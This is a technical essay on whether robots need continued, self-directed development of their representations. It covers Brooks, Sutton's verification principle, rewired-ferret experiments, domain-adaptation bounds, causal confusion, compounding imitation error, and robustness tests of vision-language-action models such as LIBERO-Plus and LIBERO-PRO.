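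A neural network is a more serious candidate than a table of states because it doesn't have to encounter every combination of the 60 features. It can learn that a wet floor makes no difference to folding towels, and a verbal instruction can tell it which task it is doing. The calculation above therefore counts against tables of states much more than against large learned representations. The premise needs further support to count against the latter, from something like the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is always far larger than what any agent can represent. Whether networks trained on ever broader data leave out fewer of the distinctions that robots need is an empirical question.

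### Brooks and robots with fewer models

In 1991, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed a different solution, which was to give robots fewer internal representations that could be wrong. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), which takes its title from his paper, quotes his complaint that AI programs of the time described a chair as something a person could sit or stand on, and little else. He argued that researchers had already done the difficult work of abstraction, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search". Weng and colleagues would agree with that diagnosis, but Brooks drew a different conclusion. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors fairly directly, with no central model of the world and no explicit goals.

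Doing without a map is a good way to avoid the problem of representations going out of date. If someone moves an armchair, a robot without a map can't be misled by the chair's old position, since it reacts only to where the chair is now.

Doing without a map helps less when a robot lacks a distinction it needs. A robot that turns whenever its range sensor reads less than half a metre will turn at both walls and curtains, with or without a map. Its designer chose the sensor and the half-metre threshold, and the resulting connection between sensor and motor groups walls and curtains together. That connection is itself a representation in the broad sense used here.

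Brooks later denied that he wanted no representation at all, and said that a robot could have partial models of the world. The philosopher Andy Clark thought that internal models would become more necessary as tasks became more "representation-hungry", meaning more concerned with things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. Fetching a cup from a kitchen the robot can't see is a modest example. Brooks's proposal therefore makes less of a robot's behaviour depend on a fixed description, but the argument for continued development still applies to the rest.

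### What retuning and new representations can supply

Weng and Zhang explain why ordinary learning did not solve the problem in hand-built robots: the human designer's representation defines the parameters that learning adjusts. Let $f$ be the fixed step that turns sensor readings $x$ into the robot's description $f(x)$, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the rule that chooses an action, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. If two situations $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same description, then

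$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_\theta(f(x_1)) = \pi_\theta(f(x_2)) \text{ for every } \theta.$$

If $f$ represents two situations identically, no setting of $\theta$ will make the robot treat them differently, so the third premise is close to a logical truth as long as $f$ stays fixed. When a neural network keeps learning, training can also change $f$ and may separate two situations that used to look the same, which counts as forming a new representation. The premise is therefore an argument against confining learning to what comes after $f$, not against learning in neural networks.

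Forming new representations also has a limit, because $f$ can only work with what is in $x$. Stoytchev's example is a blind robot, which cannot learn what "red" means. Humans often get round such limits with instruments. We can't sense magnetic fields, but a compass turns their direction into the position of a needle, which we can see. A robot can sometimes do something similar by acting, as the cleaning robot did with its gentle push. If no action reveals the difference, the robot can't learn it through self-directed development, and a person will have to fit another sensor.

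### Who checks what the robot knows

Sutton's verification principle is the best-known defence of the premise about repair. As Stoytchev quotes it, an AI can "create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify" it for itself.

Sutton describes a robot that recognises something as a doorway and then can't pass through it. A typical robot of the time would not register this as a recognition mistake and would keep misclassifying similar things until a person corrected it. A chair detector has the same weakness if people have to tell it which things are chairs. But a robot that has routines for sitting down and can measure whether they succeeded can check and improve its own detector for a "sittable thing".

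This kind of checking takes a lot of work, as Sutton admits. It takes one line to tell a robot that it can reach the lunchroom by going down a floor. To verify that line, the robot needs routines for finding the stairs, climbing down them, coping with a closed stairway and recognising the lunchroom. It also needs a separate test of whether it has arrived, since a robot can carry out a procedure without being able to tell whether it worked.

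Stoytchev takes the principle as self-evident and adds that programmers can't be expected to fix their robots every time a hidden assumption fails. The principle also implies that what a robot learns will be specific to its body and history. For example, a robot can't grasp an object too thick for its gripper, though another robot with a larger hand may be able to. Two robots with the same software may therefore come to represent the same object differently. If that happens often, an engineer will struggle to write one correction that suits them all.

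The principle is less self-evident than Stoytchev supposes. A delivery robot can rely for years on a street map that it mostly cannot check, because surveyors keep the map up to date. Whether such maintenance is too much work for people depends on how many robots share the same faults. One software update can correct a thousand robots of the same model that all mistake glass panels for doorways. Stoytchev's view becomes much more plausible if each robot fails in a way peculiar to its own household, since a thousand robots would then need a thousand repairs.

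A robot that develops its own representations may also fail to correct them in time. If the first failure is fatal, learning from it comes too late, whether engineers or the robot make the correction. Uber's repaired software came about six months after the Tempe crash. A car that developed its own categories would have saved the pedestrian only if it had already learned, from harmless encounters, that people cross roads away from crosswalks.

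Even if we accept the verification principle in full, it mainly supports the claim that robots must keep adapting. A robot that corrects its doorway detector still has the category "doorway" that somebody gave it. The argument for new categories needs the further premise that some errors will persist however well the robot tunes its detectors. Sutton goes further and wants an AI to maintain its own representations, which need not match anyone else's, but a robot could follow his principle without ever inventing a new representation.

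### Who chooses what the robot learns

The argument for self-direction needs a further premise, for which Stoytchev and Doncieux et al. give different reasons. Stoytchev points out that what is worth exploring next depends on what the robot has just mastered. The robot should be drawn to what it can partly predict, because it has nothing left to learn from what it predicts perfectly, and what it can't predict at all is still too hard. Once it has mastered its own movements, for example, it should turn to moving objects.

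Stoytchev's evidence includes an experiment by the psychologist John Watson with 16-week-old infants. The infants watched a woman's face on a screen, and when they kicked, the face became animated for two seconds. Watson varied the delay between the kick and the animation, and the infants paid more attention when the face did not respond immediately. This suggests that infants prefer events they control imperfectly. However, a preference in infants is only indirect evidence about how a robot would learn best.

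Doncieux and colleagues point out that a robot that works for years will often have no task, and so no reward to guide it. They propose giving it intrinsic motivations, which drive it to explore and build representations without relying on task rewards.

Both are reasons to give a robot a way to choose when nobody chooses for it, but neither shows that a teacher who watches its progress would choose worse. Weng and colleagues expected robots to develop "with some supervision by humans", and the person minding their robot SAIL pressed a "good" or a "bad" button to encourage or discourage it. Stoytchev also acknowledges that learning from other people's experience saves time.

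Weng and Zhang do rule out a teacher who edits the robot's representation directly. After the robot's birth, people can influence it only through its sensors and effectors, as they would a child. Under this rule, the robot could still form its own representations from lessons chosen by someone else. Such a robot would satisfy the first four premises and their conclusion, so self-direction is the least well supported of the three claims.

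### The developmental program is fixed too

According to Weng and Zhang, designers cannot change the developmental program once the robot is born. The robot can change parts of its internal state, for example by shifting its attention, but the program that governs these changes stays the same. The robot therefore relies on a fixed program to move beyond its fixed representation, and the designers of that program could not foresee more than anyone else.

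A fixed procedure can still produce results that nobody listed, just as a few rules of grammar generate sentences no one has written. Weng and colleagues add that developmental principles are simpler than the world. The light reaching one pixel of a camera depends on the lighting, the shape and surface of the object, the viewing angle and the camera itself. Someone programming a particular visual task has to study these factors. A developmental program can instead extract the main statistical patterns in the camera's signals, such as their average and the directions in which they vary most, whatever causes them.

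But there are also things a given learning procedure cannot learn. Sloman and Chappell cite a 1972 experiment in which rats readily learned that water with a certain taste made them sick and that a bell meant a shock. When the experimenters swapped the pairings, so that a noise came before sickness and a taste before a shock, the rats failed to learn either one. This bias suits a world in which bad food makes rats ill, but if sounds made them ill, they could not learn the connection.

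Sloman and Chappell conclude that the most powerful learners, including humans, depend on elaborate innate mechanisms. In their view, these mechanisms embody general knowledge of space, time, motion and causation, and of how possible environments can differ. If they are right, the designers of a developmental program must get a great deal right in advance and can't leave it all to experience.

The objection rules out only the most sweeping version of the argument. If everything fixed in advance were bound to fail, the developmental program would fail too, since it is also fixed in advance. Supporters have to claim instead that a fixed way of learning will cope with more unforeseen situations than a fixed representation will. Whether that is true depends on the particular program and representation, and only experiments with robots can settle it.

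### What rewired ferrets show

Weng and colleagues looked to the brain for evidence that one fixed program can form very different representations. One of them, Mriganka Sur, had taken part in experiments in which researchers redirected newborn ferrets' visual signals to the part of the brain that normally processes sound.

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) report cutting off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for sound. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead, and it passed their signals to the primary auditory cortex. In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a certain angle, and cells that respond to similar angles lie together in an orderly map. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were just as sharply tuned to particular angles.

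The map in the rewired cortex was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, where cells' preferred angles are arranged like the spokes of a wheel around certain points. Normal visual cortex had about 4.5 of these points per square millimetre, and the rewired cortex had about 1.1. Connections between cells also differed. With a single injection of dye, Sharma and colleagues found about 12 patches of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex, but the rewired patches were larger and less regular than the visual ones. These comparisons used few animals, with four rewired and three normal ones for the maps. Sharma and colleagues conclude that input directs how the cortex develops "within limits".

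An earlier paper, *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found a two-dimensional map of the retina where ferrets normally have a one-dimensional map of sound frequencies. The thalamus changed less; its cells kept their normal arrangement, according to the review *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*.

The ferrets could also use the rewired cortex. After researchers trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, the ferrets treated light that reached them through the rewired pathway as light. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, this ability largely disappeared.

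Weng and colleagues took the ferrets as a sign that the same developmental principles work for sight and sound. The neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept the findings but see less in them. Visual and auditory cortex have a similar basic architecture, so the auditory cortex may have applied a computation it already had to a new input. Nobody knows whether the same would happen if visual signals went to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. They also note that detecting a light doesn't require sensitivity to angles, so the behaviour doesn't show that the ferrets used their new map. (Rewired ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision, which is somewhat more than detection.)

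This disagreement does not matter much to the argument about robots, because a general computation that forms a visual map from visual input and an auditory map from auditory input is roughly what Weng and colleagues want from a developmental program. The ferret experiments are good evidence that such a computation is possible, at least among similar areas of the brain. They also make it less plausible that every useful representation has to be written in advance.

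The ferret experiments are much weaker evidence that a robot should keep forming representations while it is in use. Researchers rewired the ferrets at a day old, before most of the relevant connections had formed, so an engineer could take the results as support for training a neural network on plenty of data and then freezing it. Makin and Krakauer argue that later changes in the brain mostly strengthen what is already there. They describe mice in which a small stroke had destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker. Nearby neurons that already responded to that whisker began to respond more strongly, but no additional neurons took it over. Even this change happened only when researchers had plucked the other whiskers, and in a robot it would count as retuning existing representations rather than forming new ones.

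People still form new concepts as adults, whenever they learn a new trade or game. Makin and Krakauer don't deny this, since they are writing about the functions of brain areas. But it doesn't follow that robots must form new concepts too. Animals have to learn for themselves partly because no one can update their brains remotely or copy one animal's learning into another. Sloman and Chappell suggest that the genome may also lack room for everything an adult of some species needs to know. A robot's makers can change its software remotely and copy one robot's learning to a thousand others, so the premise about repair, which holds for every wild animal, has to be argued separately for each kind of robot.

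## Why learned representations also fail when conditions change

When a robot's representation is learned, training keeps whatever helps predict the demonstrators' actions in the recordings, so no engineer has to guess which distinctions will matter. But the network may never learn a distinction that made no difference in the recordings, and it may rely on a coincidence that held throughout them as if it always held.

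### Changed inputs and changed answers

A robot trained on daylight recordings receives darker images when it works in the evening, but it should still pick up a towel by the same corner. Researchers call this covariate shift. Some inputs $x$ become more or less common, which changes $P(x)$, but the right action $y$ for each input stays the same, so $P(y \mid x)$ does not change.

A robot might learn to put yoghurt pots in the general waste before the town starts to recycle them. After the change, the pots look the same but belong in a different bin, so this time $P(y \mid x)$ has changed.

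A robot's representation partly determines which of these changes it faces. When the cleaning robot moved to a building with more curtains, the right way to treat a curtain stayed the same, so a robot that could tell curtains from walls would have met only a change in its inputs. The cleaning robot described both as "blocked", so it received the same input as before, but the probability that it should push in response rose from 0.2 to 0.6.

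### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a rule learned in one setting can do in another. They considered rules $h$ that choose between two answers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_{new}(h) \le \varepsilon_{old}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(old, new) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\,[\varepsilon_{old}(h') + \varepsilon_{new}(h')].$$

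Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of cases a rule gets wrong. Any two available rules disagree on some share of cases, and the divergence $d$ measures how much that share can differ between the two settings. The divergence depends only on the inputs, so engineers can estimate it without knowing the right answers. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error a single rule can reach across both settings.

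To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the lowest combined error. In the new setting, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the new setting is at most their rate in the old setting plus half the divergence. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

If the cleaning robot has only the label "blocked", always turning has a combined error of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and always pushing has 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so $\lambda$ is the lower of the two, 0.8. If the robot can also record whether a surface gives way, one rule is right in both buildings and $\lambda$ falls to 0.

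| | Only "blocked" | With "gives way" |
|---|---|---|
| Error in first building | 0.2 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 0 | 0.4 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bound for second building | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Actual error in second building | 0.6 | 0 |

With the poorer representation, the buildings look identical, so the divergence is zero. An engineer who checked only whether the robot's inputs had changed would find nothing wrong. With the richer representation, the buildings look different, but this does no harm because the robot can handle both kinds of surface.

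More data from the first building can't reduce $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ depends on the two settings, the representation and the available rules. A high $\lambda$ is therefore a problem for a frozen robot, but it doesn't mean the robot needs a new representation. For the yoghurt pots, $\lambda$ is 1 because any rule that is right before the change is wrong after it, yet a robot that relearns which bin to use will make no errors with the categories it already has. Whether retuning is enough depends on the lowest error possible in the new setting alone, which is 0 for the waste-sorting robot and 0.4 for the cleaning robot.

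Learning a representation can even raise $\lambda$. One popular technique trains a network to represent two settings so that they look alike, in the hope that a rule learned in one will work in the other. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where this fails badly. The old inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 for the upper half. The new inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 for the lower half. Answering 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere, is correct in both settings. But if the representation shifts both ranges onto the interval from 0 to 1, they match perfectly and every point needs opposite answers in the two settings, which raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

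Zhao and colleagues also proved that when the right answers occur in different proportions in two settings, making the settings look alike trades off against keeping the combined error low. The two buildings differ in this way, and the label "blocked" makes them look alike by discarding the distinction the robot needs.

### What unlabelled experience cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that an algorithm cannot reliably escape the bound by studying the new setting before it acts. The paper covers algorithms that receive examples with the right answers from the old setting, but only inputs from the new one. Earlier work had shown that a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together make successful learning possible. The paper proves that neither is enough alone, even if the right answer for each input never changes.

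In one of their examples, points from the old setting and the new one alternate closely along a line. The correct answer is 0 for every old point and 1 for every new point. Splitting the line at a threshold barely separates the old inputs from the new, and no point's answer ever changes. But a rule that fits the old points perfectly can be wrong on nearly all the new ones.

The general proof uses two possible new settings with the same inputs and opposite answers. The algorithm receives identical data in both, so it can't distinguish them. Whatever it chooses, there is a setting in which it has at least an even chance of being wrong on half the cases or more. A common remedy, giving more weight to the old examples that resemble the new inputs, doesn't avoid this. In one example it reduces the error from 1 to nearly 0, and in a very similar one it does the reverse.

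These are worst cases, and they don't show that robots will often meet such conditions. But Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even when very strong assumptions make the problem easier, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples can be unlabelled.

The results mean that a robot may not be able to tell from a thousand pictures of a new home which action is right there. The robot can get the missing kind of information by pushing a curtain and feeling it give way, but an engineer can also provide it by recording one demonstration in the home. The theorems are a good argument for feedback from the new setting, but they don't show that the robot is a better source of that feedback than the engineer.

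### Shortcuts

Suppose that the table is white in all the recordings of towel folding and brown in all the recordings of cup stacking. A network can then predict the demonstrator's movements from the colour of the table and ignore the instruction. This shortcut doesn't increase the training error, because each table colour always appears with the same instruction. Testing the network on held-back recordings from the same two rooms won't reveal the problem either. But if someone puts cups on the white table and asks a robot that relies on this shortcut to stack them, it will start making folding movements.

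Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, tested how VLA models handle a change of camera view. In a simulator, they trained a model on one group of tasks filmed only from the left and another filmed only from the right, then swapped the views. The model never completed the task it was given. Instead, it often performed a task from the group it had seen from that view in training, scoring 0.73 on a measure of such substitutions. It could evidently still act from these viewpoints, so the unfamiliar combination of task and view had led it to choose the wrong task. Two other VLA models, MiniVLA and $\pi_0$, showed the same pattern.

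Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons why VLA models are prone to shortcuts. First, robot recordings come from many separate collections, each with little variety, so a task tends to occur with the same background and camera position. Second, VLA training starts from networks that learned to describe pictures, so they retain a lot of visual detail that is irrelevant to choosing a movement.

Their remedy, DILL, changes the representation. They made altered copies of recordings, with different viewpoints, backgrounds, cameras and image noise, and trained an encoder to give copies of the same recording similar descriptions. They then trained the VLA model to predict this encoder's descriptions of the next moments of the task. With the views swapped, success rose from 0 to 0.58 and the substitution score fell to 0.05. Predicting the future wasn't enough by itself, since a model trained to predict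 an ordinary video encoder's descriptions still never succeeded and had a substitution score of 0.65.

Another experiment used a physical robot, after training in which the colour of the target object was correlated with the camera view. When this link was broken, the ordinary model followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and took the shortcut in 47.2%. With DILL, it followed the instruction in 80.2% of trials and never took the shortcut.

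The DILL results support the view that some VLA failures lie in the representation. They don't show that the robot has to repair it, since the researchers chose which visual differences to treat as irrelevant and did all the training beforehand. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background pattern may be a distraction in one place and part of the task in another. Ignoring it where it is part of the task would create the kind of aliasing that raises $\lambda$. Their method also doesn't address non-visual shortcuts, such as the wording of instructions or a particular demonstrator's habits.

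### When the camera moves

A model can fail from a new viewpoint without relying on a shortcut. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different cause, a mismatch between two parts of the model. A visual encoder turns each image into lists of numbers called tokens, and the rest of the model uses these and the instruction to choose movements. A new camera position shifts the tokens away from the values the rest of the model learned to use.

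To test this, Li and colleagues left the whole of the VLA model $\pi_{0.5}$ unchanged and inserted a simple correction after the visual encoder. It multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in a token by one factor and adds another, with the same factors for every image:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma) \odot F + \beta.$$

Setting these roughly 4,000 values using one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint raised success in simulation from 48.5% to 87.1%. Retraining with about 467 million adjustable parameters reached 90.3%.

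Like any retuning applied to a fixed encoder's output, the correction can't separate images that the encoder describes identically. The output must therefore already have contained the information the robot needed. This is strong evidence that a learned representation can fail in a new setting because it hasn't been retuned, at least when the tasks stay the same and only the camera moves. It also counts against treating a large drop in performance as proof that a robot lacks the right concepts.

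### Causal confusion

A robot that learns by imitation can also mistake an effect of an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light coming on whenever the driver brakes.

Suppose that in 1,000 images the driver brakes once for a pedestrian, and the braking lasts for 20 images. The light is still off in the first of these, on in the other 19, and stays on for one image after the driver releases the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong in only two of the 1,000 images. This rule could be much easier for a network to learn than recognising pedestrians, and its accuracy of 99.8% would look excellent.

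On the road, the network controls the brake. The network brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only when the network brakes, so the car drives into the pedestrian. If something turned the light on, the car would keep braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) says this is why the failure is also called the latching problem. The paper treats the hazard that made the driver brake as the hidden common cause of the light and the braking.

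More recordings of the same driver would contain the same correlation. Covering the dashboard would help, so a network may drive better with less information. de Haan and colleagues tested this in computer games by displaying the player's previous action as a symbol on the screen. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's actions better on recordings held back from training, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulation. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the distance measure) and needed more than twice as many interventions.

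Memory of the past is one way to overcome state aliasing, but it also contains traces of the robot's own actions, which a network can learn to copy. Most VLA models avoid part of this problem by using only current observations, but these include the robot's joint positions. A half-closed gripper could be a misleading cue like the brake light, since in the recordings it usually goes on closing. The camera-view experiments by Kim and colleagues are evidence of shortcuts in VLA models, but they didn't test for this particular confusion.

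De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as the remedy. They trained one network to act on any subset of its input variables, tested it with different subsets, and used the scores to choose which variables to keep. On two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking an expert what to do in selected situations also helped on those tasks, but not in the Atari games. The method resembles self-directed development because the system learns from the consequences of its own actions. However, it removes misleading variables from a description the system already has, and developers can run it before they freeze the robot.

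### Compounding error

An imitating robot can create its own distribution shift even when the world doesn't change. Its training data cover the situations that a competent demonstrator gets into. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly different situation, where it has less experience and is more likely to make another mistake.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the loss from compounding mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If a robot errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the demonstrator encountered, it can lose up to about $\varepsilon T^2$ steps over a task of $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, it would lose $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ step on average if its mistakes had no further consequences. With compounding, the bound is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$ steps, the whole task.

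A simple model shows where the square comes from. Suppose the robot never recovers from its first mistake. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.01 \times 0.99^{\,t-1} \times (101-t) \approx 37.$$

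For a task of 10 steps, the same calculation gives about 0.5. A task ten times as long has about 70 times the loss, because there are more chances to make a first mistake and more to lose after it.

The loss is much smaller if the robot can get back on course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, a method for teaching it to do this. The robot acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and retrain. If each mistake then loses at most $u$ steps, and the robot still errs 1% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) in the situations its own actions lead to, the expected loss is at most $u\varepsilon T$. With $u = 5$ and $T = 100$, that is 5 steps. The robot has to keep learning during this process, but it needs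 no new categories, and the expert supplies every answer.

Researchers have since disagreed about how serious the problem is without such a teacher. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth comes partly from how people had analysed and trained the imitator. They proved that, with a suitable measure of training error, the loss need only grow in proportion to the length of the task. The proof assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the network can represent that behaviour exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse once they had adjusted for the larger total reward.

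Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie are more pessimistic about robots, whose movements vary continuously. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), they argue that such guarantees rely on matching the demonstrator more exactly than is possible with continuous actions. They proved that for some systems, a smooth and deterministic imitator's error must grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is stable and the demonstrator is smooth too. If a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre grew by 10% per step, it would be more than a metre after 100 steps.

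Their proof again uses two worlds that the learner can't tell apart. The demonstrations fit two systems that respond differently to the same command, so a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. Several current practices in robot learning can avoid the worst of this, including committing to a short series of movements at a time, as many VLA models do, and collecting demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations. In a simulation of one of these difficult systems, executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the error. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success from demonstrations alone if the system itself is unstable. Their result for stable systems doesn't cover learners that commit to several movements at a time, so it may not apply to many VLA models. It also doesn't measure how often robots fail for this reason.

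### Do robust agents need a causal model?

Shortcuts and causal confusion both come from relying on correlations that a change in conditions can break. A causal model represents what influences what, so it can be used to predict which correlations will survive. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that chooses well across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

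The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. In the cleaning robot's first building, suppose an experimenter doesn't know what share $c$ of the blocked patches are curtains. The experimenter swaps each patch for a curtain with probability $q$ and tells the robot $q$. The share of curtains is now $q + (1-q)c$, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, an ideal robot switches from turning to pushing when this share passes one half. If the robot switches at $q = 0.375$, the experimenter can infer that $c$ is 0.2. Richens and Everitt show that enough such switching points determine both the probabilities and the direction of cause and effect among all the variables that influence the payoff. If the agent is nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximately right, and its error shrinks as the agent's choices improve.

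The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine its payoff. This suits a robot that has to classify an object. It excludes Markov decision processes in which actions change later states, and so most robot control.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that some shifts require a different choice.
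- The agent copes with every mixture of "local" interventions, which set or transform a variable without regard to the others. These include changes to variables it can't observe.
- In the idealised case, the agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but never its average.

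The theorem gives some support to the case for continued development. Passive observation generally doesn't reveal which of two variables causes the other, so somebody has to intervene, and a robot intervenes whenever it acts. But its makers can also experiment, in a laboratory or a simulator, and train the results into a model before they freeze it. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for finding good decisions under these shifts. A frozen model could therefore be adequate if it contained the right variables and the robot could tell what had changed.

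That proviso matters for unforeseen situations because the theorem covers changes to a given set of variables. Richens and Everitt say that interventions don't naturally represent changes to the set itself. If a home gets a new kind of object whose behaviour depends on a variable outside the original set, the theorem doesn't establish whether the robot's old causal model will be enough.

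## How far broader training has reduced these failures

Shortcuts, causal confusion and compounding errors all tend to get worse when training data lack variety, so the obvious remedy is to collect more varied data. Developers could train a model on so many homes, objects, camera positions and tasks that the robot seldom meets anything unfamiliar, and then freeze the model. They wouldn't have to predict which situations will come up, only collect enough of them. If this works, the argument for continued development loses most of its force, because its first premise is that designers can't foresee enough.

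### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. By 2025, several VLA models were succeeding in more than 95% of attempts. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models by changing one thing at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the noise in the images or the layout of the objects.

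$\pi_0$ succeeded in 94.2% of attempts under the original conditions. Its success rate fell to 15.8% with a different camera position and to 6.6% with a different starting pose. New lighting, new textures and noisy images each lowered the rate by only about 15 percentage points. Some of the camera changes were drastic, up to doubling the distance to the table, so a large drop there is perhaps understandable. The drop with a different starting pose is harder to justify, because the camera still shows the same objects in the same places.

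Rewording the instruction did little harm to most models because they had learned to go straight from the look of the scene to a familiar series of movements. When Fei and colleagues gave one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task anyway.

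Fei and colleagues then retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs recorded under varied conditions. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Once developers have trained a model on moved cameras, a moved camera is one of the conditions it was designed to handle, so a high score there is little evidence of how the model would handle a kind of change they did not anticipate.

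When Fei and colleagues applied two changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than it would have if their effects were independent. Such interactions make it harder to cover everything in training. Seven kinds of change with ten settings each make 70 single settings but ten million combinations, and good performance on the single settings doesn't guarantee good performance on the combinations.

### Higher scores a year later

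By November 2026, the scores were much better. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that their model NEO-VLA succeeded in 89.7% of attempts on the LIBERO-Plus tasks. The figures below are success rates in per cent on the finished set of 10,030 tasks, so the $\pi_0$ figures differ slightly from those above.

| Change | $\pi_0$ | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on varied conditions | $\pi_{0.5}$ | NEO-VLA |
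|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8 | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| Starting pose | 6.0 | 30.3 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| Instruction | 58.8 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 96.9 |
| Layout | 68.9 | 77.6 | 84.5 | 82.4 |
| All tasks | 53.6 | 79.5 | 84.4 | 89.7 |

The table doesn't establish that more data caused the improvement. NEO-VLA's main training set combined nine public collections totaling 2.2 million recordings and about 9,900 hours, more than a third of which came from simulation. Its developers then added their own recordings. But $\pi_0$ also had about 10,000 hours of robot data, so the number of hours alone can't explain the improvement. NEO-VLA also has a different design: it has no separately trained image encoder, and the part that produces movements can use early stages of the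 visual processing. Fan and colleagues took the other models' scores from another team's report, and they warn that simulator versions, camera setups, training data and test procedures differ between papers.

In a more controlled comparison, three networks learned from the same robot recordings and used the same component to produce movements. NEO-VLA's network scored 95.3% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, while the two with separate image encoders scored 90.8% and 91.0%. This doesn't isolate the cause of NEO-VLA's robustness, because the comparison used only the ordinary tasks and the networks had previously learned from different images and text.

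Still, some of the progress appears real. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test for two-armed robots, developers can train a model on tidy scenes and then test it in randomized ones. FastWAM's score fell from 77.8% in tidy scenes to 1.9% in randomized ones, while NEO-VLA's fell only from 75.8% to 69.4%. Both models were frozen, so freezing alone doesn't determine how badly a model will fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

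### Moved objects and changed tasks

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, object that the ordinary LIBERO test uses the same tasks as the training, with objects shifted so slightly that a person can't see the difference. Among other changes, they moved the objects further and altered the task. In one trial they removed the salad dressing, and the arm still reached for the dressing's usual place and closed its gripper on air.

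NEO-VLA did well on this test when only the objects' appearance (84.3%) or the wording of the instruction (98.0%) changed. It succeeded in 3.0% of attempts when the objects moved and 6.3% when the task changed, compared with 20.8% and 0.8% for $\pi_{0.5}$. The 6.3% makes the 98.0% weaker evidence that NEO-VLA follows instructions, since a model that ignored them would also do well on reworded instructions and badly on new tasks.

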